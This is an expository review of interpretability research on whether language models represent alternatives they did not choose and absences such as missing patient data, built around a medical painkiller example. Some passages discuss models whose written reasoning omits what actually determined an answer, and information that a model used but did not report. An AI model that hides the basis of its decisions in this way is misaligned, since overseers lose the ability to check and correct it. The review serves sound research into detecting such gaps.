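A task with two correct answers lets researchers look inside a model for the answer it didn't give. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find paths through random graphs. The prompt lists pairs of connected nodes in random order, and the model must write a path from node 1 to node 2. Each graph has two correct paths, such as 1–11–8–2 and 1–17–13–2, and a decoy path that shares no nodes with them. Correct paths have four nodes in the short version of the task and six in the long one.

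A probe might learn to solve the graph itself, so the researchers compressed the hidden states instead. Their compressor takes the hidden states from the whole prompt, at every layer except the last, and turns them into a single vector. It replaces this vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, and a decoder tries to rebuild the hidden states from that entry. Training therefore favours entries that preserve the main differences between prompts. Each prompt ends up with one code, Z, and a second compressor gives each path a code, Y. The mutual information between them is

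I(Z; Y) = Σ p(z, y) log [p(z, y) / (p(z) p(y))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of codes. It is zero if the prompt's code says nothing about the path's code. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divided the mutual information for the unused correct path by that for the decoy, using only graphs that the model had solved.

Researchers compared ordinary training, in which the model learns to predict the next token, with training in which it also learns to predict several later tokens.

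| Training objective | Short paths, ratio | Accuracy | Long paths, ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 0.92 | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 0.88 | 1.82 | 0.85 |

All four ratios are above 1, so the hidden states carried more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy. In both versions, the objective with the higher accuracy also had the higher ratio, but the accuracy difference on short paths is within the variation between training runs. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent difference between the objectives.

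This is much better evidence than a positive output probability. The prompt contains the links of all three paths, so hidden states that merely stored the prompt should have given a ratio near 1. Ruling out the nodes on the chosen path would also have helped as much with the decoy as with the other correct path. The hidden states therefore probably reflected which paths reach the goal.

The models may have worked backwards from node 2, which would lead them along both correct paths. On short graphs, the prompt's code contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, as one would expect from a backward search. If so, the representation of the unused path could be a by-product of finding the chosen one.

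The ratios don't show how much information there was. A ratio of 7.6 could come from 0.76 bits against 0.1, or from 0.076 against 0.01. The ratios would also rise if the compressor described decoys less well than correct paths. Because they are averages over many graphs, they can't show that a model encoded the alternative in any particular graph. The researchers also didn't remove the information about the unused path to see whether the choice changed.

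### Decoding a rejected branch

*Before the Choice* offers three possible explanations for why a probe might be able to decode the second painkiller from the medical model's hidden states. The hidden states may encode general relations, such as which drugs treat pain. The model may have computed the second drug's consequences while it processed these notes. Or the probe may have learned to reconstruct the drug from other information. More than one of these can be true, and the probe's accuracy alone isn't enough to determine which.

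The paper's framework distinguishes future-directed content, the processing that builds or transforms it, and its guidance of the choice, which roughly match *encoded*, *worked through* and *used*. It proposes four kinds of experiment:

- Change the alternative while keeping the choice fixed, and see whether the signal changes.
- Compare the probe with simpler ways to reconstruct the alternative.
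- Vary how much search the task requires, and measure changes in the hidden states.
- Alter the representation of the alternative, and see whether the choice changes.

The paper reports experiments of only the first two kinds, so it doesn't test whether a model works through an alternative or uses it.

In these experiments, a prompt describes a graph in which actions A and B lead along separate branches to rewards. The model answers with the letter of the better action. Three of the four models screened did little better than chance. In a further check, the fourth, Gemma-4-31B-it, chose correctly on all 60 simpler graphs and 48 of 60 deeper ones. The experiments then tested whether a probe could identify a node on the rejected branch from this model's hidden state just before the answer.

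The study used the second node on the rejected branch. The original plan was to use the last node, but in all 300 pilot graphs a simple program could have found that node from the lowest reward printed in the prompt, without following a path.

The probe had to pick the right node from six candidates in both graphs of a related pair, which random guessing would achieve 2.8% of the time. It succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs. A simple predictor using seven features of the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5%. The criterion was fixed in advance and the test was run only once, so the result is clearly negative for this probe.

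Follow-up experiments showed that the probe, which represented each node by a fixed vector for its label, worked poorly. It couldn't even identify the first node on the chosen branch, although that node is explicitly given in the prompt. A new probe that used vectors from the positions where the model had processed the labels identified the target in both graphs of a pair up to 69% of the time.

However, only two nodes were at the target's depth, one on each branch. A method that identified the node on the chosen branch and named the other succeeded 82% of the time. A probe that read only the chosen branch could therefore appear to read the rejected one. The same problem would arise if the doctor's notes named just two painkillers and a probe could tell which one the model was about to recommend.

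The last experiment removed this shortcut. It gave the rejected branch two continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and swapped them between two matched graphs. In the main condition, the lines that differ come after both labels in the prompt, so the causal mask makes the hidden states at the labels identical in the two graphs. A probe that relied only on these states and the model's choice would give the same answer twice and be right once. To beat 50%, a probe needs information from the hidden state just before the answer.

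| What the probe had to identify | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First node on the chosen branch, from 12 candidates | 88.6% |
| Continuation of the chosen branch, from 2 | 75.6% |
| Continuation of the rejected branch, changed lines after the labels | 52.1% |
| Continuation of the rejected branch, changed lines before the labels | 70.3% |

The 52.1% is not significantly different from chance (p = 0.18). The probe did much better on the chosen branch, so it could read at least some information of this kind. When the changed lines came before the labels, it also identified the rejected continuation fairly well. In that condition, probes without the state just before the answer did no better than chance, which suggests that the signal came from combining that state with the labels' states.

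Matched pairs also make it easy to miscalculate chance. The original plan defined success as the probe being right in both graphs, and set the chance level at 25%. But a probe that always changes its answer between the two graphs will get both right half the time, even if its answers are unrelated to which continuation is correct. In simulations of such a probe, the original rule produced a false discovery every time. The study therefore scored each graph separately.

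The result for the main condition doesn't show that Gemma failed to represent the rejected branch. The 95% interval runs from 48.0% to 55.7%, so the probe may have missed a weak signal. The model also didn't need to retain this information, because the swap doesn't change which action is better. It could compare the rewards on the two branches and discard the routes. In the earlier graphs, a linear probe could read the difference in rewards quite accurately, although the prompt included the rewards. Similarly, the medical model could encode that the second painkiller is slightly weaker without encoding whether it is safe for the kidneys.

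### What resampling can establish

Researchers can also look for alternatives by rerunning a model from partway through its answer. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5, now a very old model, in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). They generated one answer by choosing the most likely token at every step. At each position, they tried up to ten of the most likely tokens, excluding any with a probability below 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each. They weighted the final answers by their probabilities to get a distribution over answers at every position.

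For one question, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, remained the most likely final answer until the 34th token. The model then wrote "Mia" where it could have written "Robin", and nearly all the probability moved to Mia Sara, the wrong actress. In a maths problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket. Bigelow and colleagues tested 30 questions for most tasks. The share of questions with at least one abrupt change ranged from 0% for coin flips to 63% for joining the last letters of names.

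Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied the idea to whole sentences in the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They generated 100 continuations that kept a given sentence and 100 that began just before it. From the second group they used only those in which the replacement sentence, T, had a different meaning from the original, S. If A and A′ are the final answers with S and T, the sentence's importance is

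D_KL[p(A′ | T differs from S) ‖ p(A)]

A sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answer distributions with the original sentence and with replacements, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. If the model gives the right answer 80% of the time with the original sentence and 30% with replacements, and there is only one wrong answer, the importance is 0.58.

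They analyzed one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten hard maths problems. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt were more important on average than those that did calculations. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was initially going to answer 20, because each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, but the leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. The 13th sentence of the solution proposed converting the number to decimal first, and the chance of a correct answer rose sharply. If they had forced an answer immediately after that sentence, they would have missed its importance, because the model still had to do the conversion.

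Which sentences matter probably depends on the task. In a five-day course project in 2026, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz resampled a model's reasoning about 18 ambiguous, invented criminal cases and found that the important sentences mostly recalled facts. They also trained probes on another model to predict whether it would say "guilty" or "innocent" if forced to give a verdict at once. The best probe correctly predicted which verdict was ahead for up to 95% of sentences in new cases. However, the probes were trained to predict only a single number for which verdict was ahead, and the prompt had named both verdicts. A probe could predict this number without using any information about why the other verdict might be right.

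Resampling alone shows that an alternative is possible and where it becomes more or less likely, but not that the model represents it. Before the 34th token, the "Mia" and "Robin" runs have the same text and therefore the same hidden states. Those states determine the probabilities of both names, but the model may compute everything else about Robin Tunney only after "Robin" enters the text.

The method is still useful for finding places to apply a probe. If a probe on the shared hidden state predicted details of the "Robin" continuations better than a good predictor given only the text, that would be evidence that the model had encoded some consequences of an answer it didn't give.

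### Planned rhymes

Poetry provides a different kind of evidence, because a rhyme constrains a line before the model reaches the end of it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines the internal mechanisms that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to write a couplet rhyming "grab it" with "starving rabbit". Anthropic had guessed that the model wrote such lines word by word, without much forethought.

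An online review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline before the second line, so the model had activated at least two possible endings before it wrote any of that line. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, when researchers suppressed a feature for words that rhyme with "it", the line ended in "jaguar". When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature but kept the rhyme feature, it ended in "habit".

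These interventions are strong evidence that the model used "rabbit" and the rhyme to choose its ending, but weaker evidence that it represented "habit", the alternative it didn't take. The model might have represented "habit" only in the altered run, once "rabbit" was removed. However, the feature at the newline in the original run suggests that the model had already encoded "habit".

Researchers could test whether "habit" affected the original choice by suppressing its feature and leaving the feature for "rabbit" alone. If this changed the probability of "rabbit" more than suppressing an unrelated word's feature does, the two candidates would be interacting. Otherwise, "habit" might have been encoded as an alternative without affecting the decision.

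### Answers that a model recognises but rarely generates

A model can recognise an alternative as correct but almost never output it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inside-Out* with about 1,700 factual questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it hadn't come up. They then paired correct answers with incorrect ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranked the correct answer higher.

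One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Gemma 2 9B's output probabilities ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, with "BMW" at 0.761 and "Volvo Buses" near zero. Asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five pairs correctly. A linear probe, trained on other questions to separate correct from incorrect answers, ranked all eight correctly and put "Volvo Buses" first.

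Across the models, the probe scored an average of 40% higher than the best method based on output probabilities, from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. In about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model hadn't generated it in 1,000 attempts. Some of these cases may be luck, because a random ranking puts the right answer above n wrong ones with probability 1/(n + 1). But the probe's overall advantage was statistically significant for every model and type of question.

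The probe reads Gemma's hidden state after the model has processed both the question and a proposed answer. When the proposed answer is "Volvo Buses", those words are already in the context, and attention heads can match them with the question and retrieve related facts from the model's weights. The result is good evidence that the weights contain the knowledge needed to recognise the answer, but little evidence that the model activated that knowledge unprompted. It therefore does not show that "Volvo Buses" was in the hidden states when Gemma was about to answer "BMW".

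Similarly, a doctor who asks "Would paracetamol be safer?" might get a correct yes from a model that encoded nothing about paracetamol when it recommended the first drug. The question supplies the alternative, just as a presence check supplies the missing item, and judging an option is often easier than generating it. The missed answers in *Inside-Out* were within the model's knowledge but almost never appeared in its output. The paper is therefore better evidence that unexamined alternatives exist than that models represent them.

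A probe that reads only the hidden state at the end of each of Gekhman and colleagues' questions could test whether a model represents an answer before anyone suggests it. The probe would have to pick the right answer from plausible candidates that the model never processes. The test would also need a control that gets the question's words but no hidden states, because the word "Volvo" in the question already favours "Volvo Buses". Success on answers that the model never generates would be evidence that it had encoded them unprompted.

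### Noticed but not worked through

The doctor would find it especially useful to detect that the model had encoded the second painkiller but hadn't checked whether it was safe. None of these experiments demonstrates this. "Habit" comes closest, since the model apparently encoded it before writing the line, but the results don't show whether the model had also worked out how a line could lead to that word. In the path task, the unused path differed from the decoy because it reached the goal, so the model had probably worked it through at least partly.

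A reasoning model can leave a more visible trace of an alternative. It might write "paracetamol is another option" and then discuss only the first drug. That sentence is good evidence that paracetamol came up. The written reasoning doesn't mention kidneys, but the model may still have considered them within its layers, because written reasoning can omit what determined an answer.

A convincing test would need to check separately whether the model represents the drug and whether it represents the drug's consequences for this patient. Researchers could use one probe to detect the drug's identity and another to detect a conclusion that requires combining the drug with the notes, such as whether it is safe at this patient's level of kidney function. They would first check that the second probe works when the model is asked to evaluate the drug. If they could then decode the identity but not the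 conclusion before an ordinary recommendation, the model would probably have encoded the drug without evaluating it for this patient.

To represent the drug *as unexamined*, the model would also need a signal that is present for different options before it evaluates them and absent afterward. If strengthening that signal made the model go back and check the second painkiller against the kidney disease, the model would have a signal it could use to identify the comparison it had skipped.

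## Components that respond to the absence of something

A signal that an option is unexamined would have to stay active until the model evaluated that option, and then fall. Neural networks contain units that stay active until something simpler appears in the input, such as a green pixel or a familiar name. Researchers identified many of these units by changing inputs and activations.

### How a unit can encode an absence

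In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) define encoded absence through an intervention. A unit z encodes the absence of a concept c in an input x if adding c to x lowers the unit's activation:

z(x with c) < z(x without c)

The same definition works for a direction in the hidden state. A unit that responds to the absence of a concept needs a negative weight from an earlier unit that detects the concept. It also needs another source of activation, or there would be nothing to reduce.

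In the doctor's case, suppose that p is 1 when the doctor asks for a painkiller, k is 1 when the notes record kidney disease, and r is 1 when the notes contain any statement about the kidneys, good or bad. Each is otherwise 0. Two later units could combine them as follows.

| What the model reads | max(0, 2p − 3k) | max(0, 2p − 3r) |
|---|---|---|
| Painkiller request, kidney disease recorded | 0 | 0 |
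| Painkiller request, healthy kidneys recorded | 2 | 0 |
| Painkiller request, kidneys never mentioned | 2 | 2 |
| A recipe | 0 | 0 |

Both units encode an absence, but only the one that uses r distinguishes an untested patient from a healthy one. A model with only the other unit might treat an untested patient as healthy. The painkiller request supplies the activation through 2p, which limits the signal to texts where the kidneys are relevant. If a constant replaced 2p, both units would also be active for the recipe.

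Normalisation can also make a unit respond to a concept's absence, because a concept that strengthens the unit's competitors lowers the unit's share. One example is the hypothetical head that attends to a default position when no other position matches.

The definition is very broad because it includes any reduction, however small or useless. A network with many negative weights will meet it in many places, but this does not show that the network relies on the absence.

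### A motion detector and a green pixel

In fruit flies, rightward motion excites certain neurons and leftward motion inhibits them. An approaching predator produces motion in several directions at once, so these neurons help the fly distinguish it from something just moving right. Hesse and colleagues built a small network by hand on this principle, following the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector, a classic model of insect vision. Its first layer measures rightward motion R and leftward motion L from two video frames. The network's outputs are R − L and (R + L)/2. If each motion has a strength of 1, rightward motion alone gives outputs of 1 and 0.5, and motion in both directions gives 0 and 1.

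The researchers had set the weights themselves, so they knew that the R − L output encoded the absence of leftward motion. This let them check whether methods for explaining networks would reveal that encoding.

They also trained a small network to detect whether an image contained a green pixel among 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive weight from a unit that responds to red and blue, and a negative weight from a unit that responds to green, so training can produce the same construction. The output for "green pixel" also learned a negative weight from the red and blue unit, although those colours were equally common in both kinds of image, so a network can encode an absence that doesn't help with its task.

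### Why the usual explanations miss these units

Attribution methods divide a unit's activation among the parts of the input. For a simple weighted sum, Integrated Gradients, a common method, gives each part its weight times its value. Suppose a unit computes 2p − 3r, where p is 1 if there is a painkiller request and r is 1 if the notes include a kidney result. When there is a request but no kidney result, the attributions are 2 for the request and 0 for the result, even though the activation would be lower if the result were present.

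Feature visualisation searches for inputs that activate a unit as strongly as possible, so these inputs contain as little as possible of whatever inhibits the unit. For a unit that computes 2p − 3r, they would contain a painkiller request and nothing about kidneys, just as they would for a unit with no connection to kidneys.

Hesse and colleagues propose a small change to each method. Non-target attribution explains the score for one class on inputs from other classes. On notes with a kidney result, the attributions for 2p − 3r are 2 and −3, and the negative value shows the inhibition. Feature visualisation through minimisation looks for the inputs that activate a unit least. The activation must be measured before the network replaces negative values with zero, because afterwards an inhibited unit looks the same as an inactive one.

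In both small networks, the standard methods missed the leftward motion and the green pixel, but the modified methods highlighted them. A method that swaps parts of two images identified the green pixel as important, but couldn't show whether the network relied on its presence or absence.

Non-target attribution works only if the investigator has inputs that contain the missing concept. The same is true of minimisation when it is done by searching a dataset, as Hesse and colleagues did with photographs. Negative attributions are also noisy. In one photo classifier, they averaged 178 for images chosen for containing inhibiting patches and 112 for random images.

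### Absences in photo classifiers

Hesse and colleagues then tested three image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Two were convolutional networks, VGG19 and ResNet-50, and the third was a transformer, ViT-B/16. For each channel or neuron in the last layer before classification, the researchers took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a patch into a corner of each. The patch was either random or one of the eight that activated that channel or neuron least.

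| Classifier | Average activation, no patch | With a random patch | With a least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

The least activating patches had a significantly different effect from random ones in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 neurons in the transformer. By the paper's definition, nearly all the units in these layers encode absence.

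This result is less impressive than it sounds. In the convolutional networks, a channel's value is an average over the image, so a patch with strongly negative values lowers it even if the response to the rest of the photo stays the same. For the transformer, the researchers took the lowest value at any position, which may be the value at the patch itself.

A more informative experiment tested ResNet-50's predictions. For each correctly classified photo, the researchers found the channel that mattered most and pasted in the eight patches that activated it least. This changed 84% of predictions, compared with 8% for random patches. But the patches could also change a prediction by adding evidence for another class, as a patch showing part of a German shepherd would. When the researchers prevented the patches from raising any neuron's activation, the patches changed 8.2% of predictions, compared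 with 3.5% for random patches. So inhibition alone affects predictions, but most of the original effect came from the activation the patches added. The study used only one channel per photo, so the full effect of inhibition may be larger.

Patterns from one category often inhibited channels that respond to a similar category. For example, patterns from Leonbergers inhibited a channel that helps the network recognise Border Collies. This makes sense because ruling out a similar breed is more useful than ruling out a car. However, the researchers selected the clearest patches by hand, and some channels also responded to the absence of unrelated things.

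### A shortcut based on a missing patch

A medical classifier can become unreliable when it encodes the absence of a feature. In ISIC, a dataset of skin photographs, images of benign lesions often include colourful patches, and a network can learn to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion is benign. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this correlation by adding a patch to every benign training image and to no malignant ones.

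The usual remedy penalises the network during training if the patch contributes to the score for "benign". The researchers also penalised the patch's contribution to the score for "malignant", which they measured by non-target attribution. They then tested the networks on images without patches and on images where only the malignant lesions had patches.

| Training | Accuracy, no patches | Accuracy, patches on malignant lesions only |
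|---|---|---|
| Biased images, no correction | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Penalty for "benign" only | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Penalty for both scores | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Unbiased images | 0.81 | not reported |

With the usual remedy, the network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% of those with one. It had partly stopped using the patch as evidence of health but still used its absence as evidence of cancer. Penalising both scores raised the recognition rate for malignant lesions with a patch from 17% to 43%.

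Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method removes the bias, because the corrected network's accuracy on images without patches matches that of a network trained on unbiased images. This seems too generous, since the corrected network recognises 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but half as many when one is added.

A language model could learn a similar shortcut if doctors mention kidneys mostly when something is wrong with them. But all this evidence comes from image classifiers, and Hesse and colleagues leave language models to future work. The equivalent experiment would add a kidney result to notes that accompany a painkiller request and look for features whose activation falls. Adding a list of allergies should not change the activation of those features.

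### How language models process "not"

Language models often have to process absences that the text states explicitly. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They wrote 162 questions in four formats each and paired every prompt with a version without the negation. Each pair had two candidate answers, one correct for each version.

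They measured accuracy as the share of prompts for which the model scored the correct candidate higher. They also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which adding the negation shifted the scores in the right direction, even if the wrong answer still scored higher. They then disabled attention at the last position from a chosen layer onward by letting that position attend only to itself and the first token.

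| Model | Accuracy without negation (%) | With negation (%) | Sensitivity (%) | With negation, later heads disabled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

The high sensitivity suggests that the models process the negation but something else outweighs it, even though an accuracy near 50% looks like guessing. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to "shortcut" heads in the middle and later layers, which promote words that usually go with the topic, such as "frog" after "amphibian". Early in OLMo-2's training, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply before recovering, which also suggests a learned bias.

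Disabling the later heads raised accuracy by 8 to 21 percentage points. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the best layer for each model was chosen on the same prompts used to measure accuracy. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so the later heads explain only part of the failure.

Zhou and colleagues examined how Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B process negation correctly. Early heads copy information about "not" to the position of the negated word. By layer 4, a simple classifier applied at that position could detect almost perfectly whether the prompt contained a negation. In Llama, heads around layer 14 then carry information about the whole phrase to the end of the prompt. Disabling them sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, while disabling heads around layer 17 improved it.

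These heads could work by suppressing the negated concept or by promoting alternatives to it. Zhou and colleagues translated the attention outputs into words and found that "not gas" promotes "solid" and "not in Asia" promotes "America". An AI model checked the word lists and judged that a promoted word was related to the negated phrase in over 80% of examples, and that a suppressed word was related to the original concept in over 30%. The test was lenient, since one related word among the top ten in any of nine layers was enough. It also favoured promotion, because more words fit "not in Asia" than "Asia". Still, the models apparently represent many stated absences mainly through alternatives.

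The study covers only prompts with an explicit negation. A phrase like "no history of kidney disease" contains tokens that an attention head can match and copy. Notes that don't mention the kidneys have no such tokens, so a model could process stated absences perfectly and still miss an absence that the notes never state.

### Unfamiliar names

A complete question can still be about something the model never learned. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

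They then used sparse autoencoders to find features at the last token of each name. A feature's score for unknown names was the share of unknown names that activated it minus the share of known names that did. To find features that worked across all four types of name, they ranked each feature by its lowest score on any type. The top-ranked feature in the 2-billion-parameter model was active on "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist, and on the song title "Turquoise Submarine". Features for unknown names were also more active on songs released after the models' training data ended, as expected if these features track familiarity.

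To test whether the signal affects answers, Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name direction to the hidden states of the chat version of the smaller model. The model then refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, many of which it had originally answered. Adding the known-name direction slightly reduced refusals and could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. Removing the unknown-name direction from every matrix that writes to the hidden state made refusals much rarer. This result is more convincing because the vectors added in the earlier tests were about twice as long as the hidden state. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

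The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before chat training. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training reused an existing signal to control when the model refuses.

The signal also changed attention. Heads that fetch facts about a name give it more weight when the model has learned facts about it. Adding the unknown-name direction lowered this weight, even for famous names, and adding the known-name direction raised it. A head may therefore give a name little weight because the model has already encoded that it has few facts to fetch, but an attention map would show only the low weight, not the reason for it.

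Gemma reported this information poorly. When asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, the smaller model leaned toward "yes". The known-name and unknown-name directions shifted its answers to such questions only slightly, though in the expected ways.

Another feature, in an older Gemma chat model, responded to text about undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. Just before the model answered a question, this feature was on average more active when the answer would be wrong than when it would be right. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, so it was informative but would miss many errors.

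### Refusal by default

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku describes a circuit that could connect unfamiliar names to refusals. When the model completed a sentence about which sport "Michael Batkin" plays, it wrote "pickleball". When a user asked the same question in a chat, it replied that it couldn't find a record of him.

The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question. Features for known names and known answers inhibit them, so the refusal is switched off for a question about Michael Jordan but stays on for one about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. Hesse and colleagues describe this construction. Here, the chat format is the source of activation and the known-name features are the detectors.

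When Anthropic's researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed these features for Jordan, the model sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the features for unknown names wasn't enough to make the model refuse to answer the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations, so the researchers think they found only part of the mechanism.

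The circuit can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Some known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and suppressing them eventually produced a refusal. Similarly, a medical model could be confident because its training covered a drug well, even though it hasn't been given the patient's kidney function.

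Not every model refuses by default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that the model it studied attempts an answer unless refusal features become active. A search through 32,768 features found one that writes the opening word of a refusal and carries its causal effect, but no comparable feature for invented answers. Those seemed to come from the ordinary answering process running without the necessary fact, although the search can't rule out a signal that the autoencoder didn't separate. The paper suggests that post-training determines which response is the default, which fits Claude's invention of a sport for Batkin outside the chat format.

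### Concepts without a detector

These circuits depend on detectors for things the network has learned. The "no green pixel" output needs a unit that responds to green, and Claude's refusal circuit needs features for familiar names. If nothing in a network responds to a concept, adding the concept to the input can't lower any unit's activation, so no unit can encode its absence.

However, the detector doesn't have to be active. A unit that computes max(0, 2p − 3r) signals a missing kidney result precisely when r is 0, so the model could encode that the result is missing even if it had no active representation of kidneys while reading these notes. The signal could lead the model to request a kidney test only if a later layer had learned to use it.

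A model can also identify a missing item through ordinary features for things that are present. In another example from Anthropic's study, the prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Claude suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active even though the prompt never named it. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

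Here the model used a likely diagnosis to identify missing information, and no unit had to encode the absence of visual symptoms. But this was a single case, and the prompt included a request for a symptom to check. The doctor who wants a painkiller gives no such hint, so the model would have to connect the drug to kidney damage on its own.

Because refusal is the default, Claude doesn't need a separate feature for every name it has never learned. None of those names switches the refusal off, so the model has a general signal that something is missing, though the signal doesn't identify what. The model still has to learn the things that do switch it off.

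Suppose a medical model is used to decide whether a patient should take a painkiller. It has a default signal for "more information needed", which switches off once the notes contain the patient's diagnosis, current drugs and kidney results. The painkiller is dangerous for people with a rare genetic variant, but the model's training never covered this. With the signal off, the model recommends the drug without asking for a genetic test.

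## Which interpretability methods could reveal a missing consideration

Suppose the hospital asks an investigator to explain why the model recommended the dangerous painkiller. The investigator has the model's weights, the patient's notes and the model's answer, which doesn't mention the kidney disease recorded on page 3 of the notes. Perhaps no usable trace of the disease reached the hidden states that produced the answer (*never encoded*, as the term is used here). The disease may instead have been *encoded but unused*. Or it may have been *used but unreported*, for example if it made the model halve the dose without giving the reason.

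The remedy depends on whether the model encoded, used and reported the kidney disease. If the model never encoded it, restating it next to the question might be enough. If the model encoded it but didn't use it, the model may need further training. If the model used it but didn't report it, the lower dose may reflect a sensible adjustment, but the doctor can't check this. An attention map can't distinguish these cases, because information can reach the answer by routes the map doesn't show.

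### Probes

To train a probe for kidney disease, the investigator needs notes labelled for its presence or absence, and so must already suspect the kidneys. The probe should do no better than chance if the kidney disease was never encoded. It should work in both of the other cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) report what looks like an extreme example of unused information. They gave Gemma-2-9B a task about nested brackets and trained a probe to read how many brackets were open at each step of the written reasoning. The probe was right 82.0% of the time, but the model's accuracy on the task was 0.0%.

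This is weaker evidence than it seems. The labels came from the reasoning steps, which apparently include the number of open brackets, so the probe may have been reading a number that had just appeared in the text. To close brackets of several types, the model must also know which types are open, and the probe didn't test for that.

### Silent features

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. The investigator can list the features that are active just before the answer, and an active kidney feature would be some evidence that the model encoded the disease. An inactive one is much harder to notice. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses autoencoders for Gemma 3 that have 16,384 features each, and only a small share of them are active at once. An inactive kidney feature would be one of thousands of inactive features, most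 of them unrelated to the patient, so the investigator would notice it only if they had already thought of kidneys.

Even then, a feature can be inactive when the model has encoded the concept. One cause is feature absorption. Suppose a model has one direction for words that start with "s" and another for the word "short". In "Sam is short", the s-word direction is active on "Sam" and "short", and the other direction is active on "short". Training penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, and it can reconstruct these three activations perfectly with only two. One feature covers every s-word except "short", and the feature for "short" supplies both directions. Researchers would label the first feature "starts with s", but it is inactive on "short" even though the model has encoded that the word starts with "s".

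A feature for kidney disease could similarly fail to activate on "diabetic nephropathy", a form of kidney disease, if a narrower feature already covers that phrase. The kidney-disease direction would still be in the hidden state, where a linear probe could find it. But to discover the failure, the investigator would need examples of nephropathy and a reason to test them.

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect other gaps. They model a hidden state as a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", plus a component of average squared length b² that varies from text to text over m other directions. The autoencoder minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the feature activations' sizes. The share of the varying component that survives is then at most

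Ψ(u) = √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

If b = 1 and λ = 0.4, at most 5.4% of the component survives when it is spread over 100 directions, and less than 0.01% when it is spread over 400. A cue of length 1 would keep an activation of 0.8. This idealised calculation assumes a perfect set of features at right angles to one another. But if a language model represents "this drug could harm this patient" as a diffuse pattern with no fixed cue, an autoencoder could lose nearly all of it.

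Active features can mislead too. Ma and colleagues tested features that other researchers' methods would identify as representing reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. For each feature, they then took a few of the words or phrases that activate it most and inserted them into the ordinary text. This made between 45% and 90% of the features significantly more active. Some of these increases were small, but in the 14 combinations for three of the models, 23% to 66% of features had large increases.

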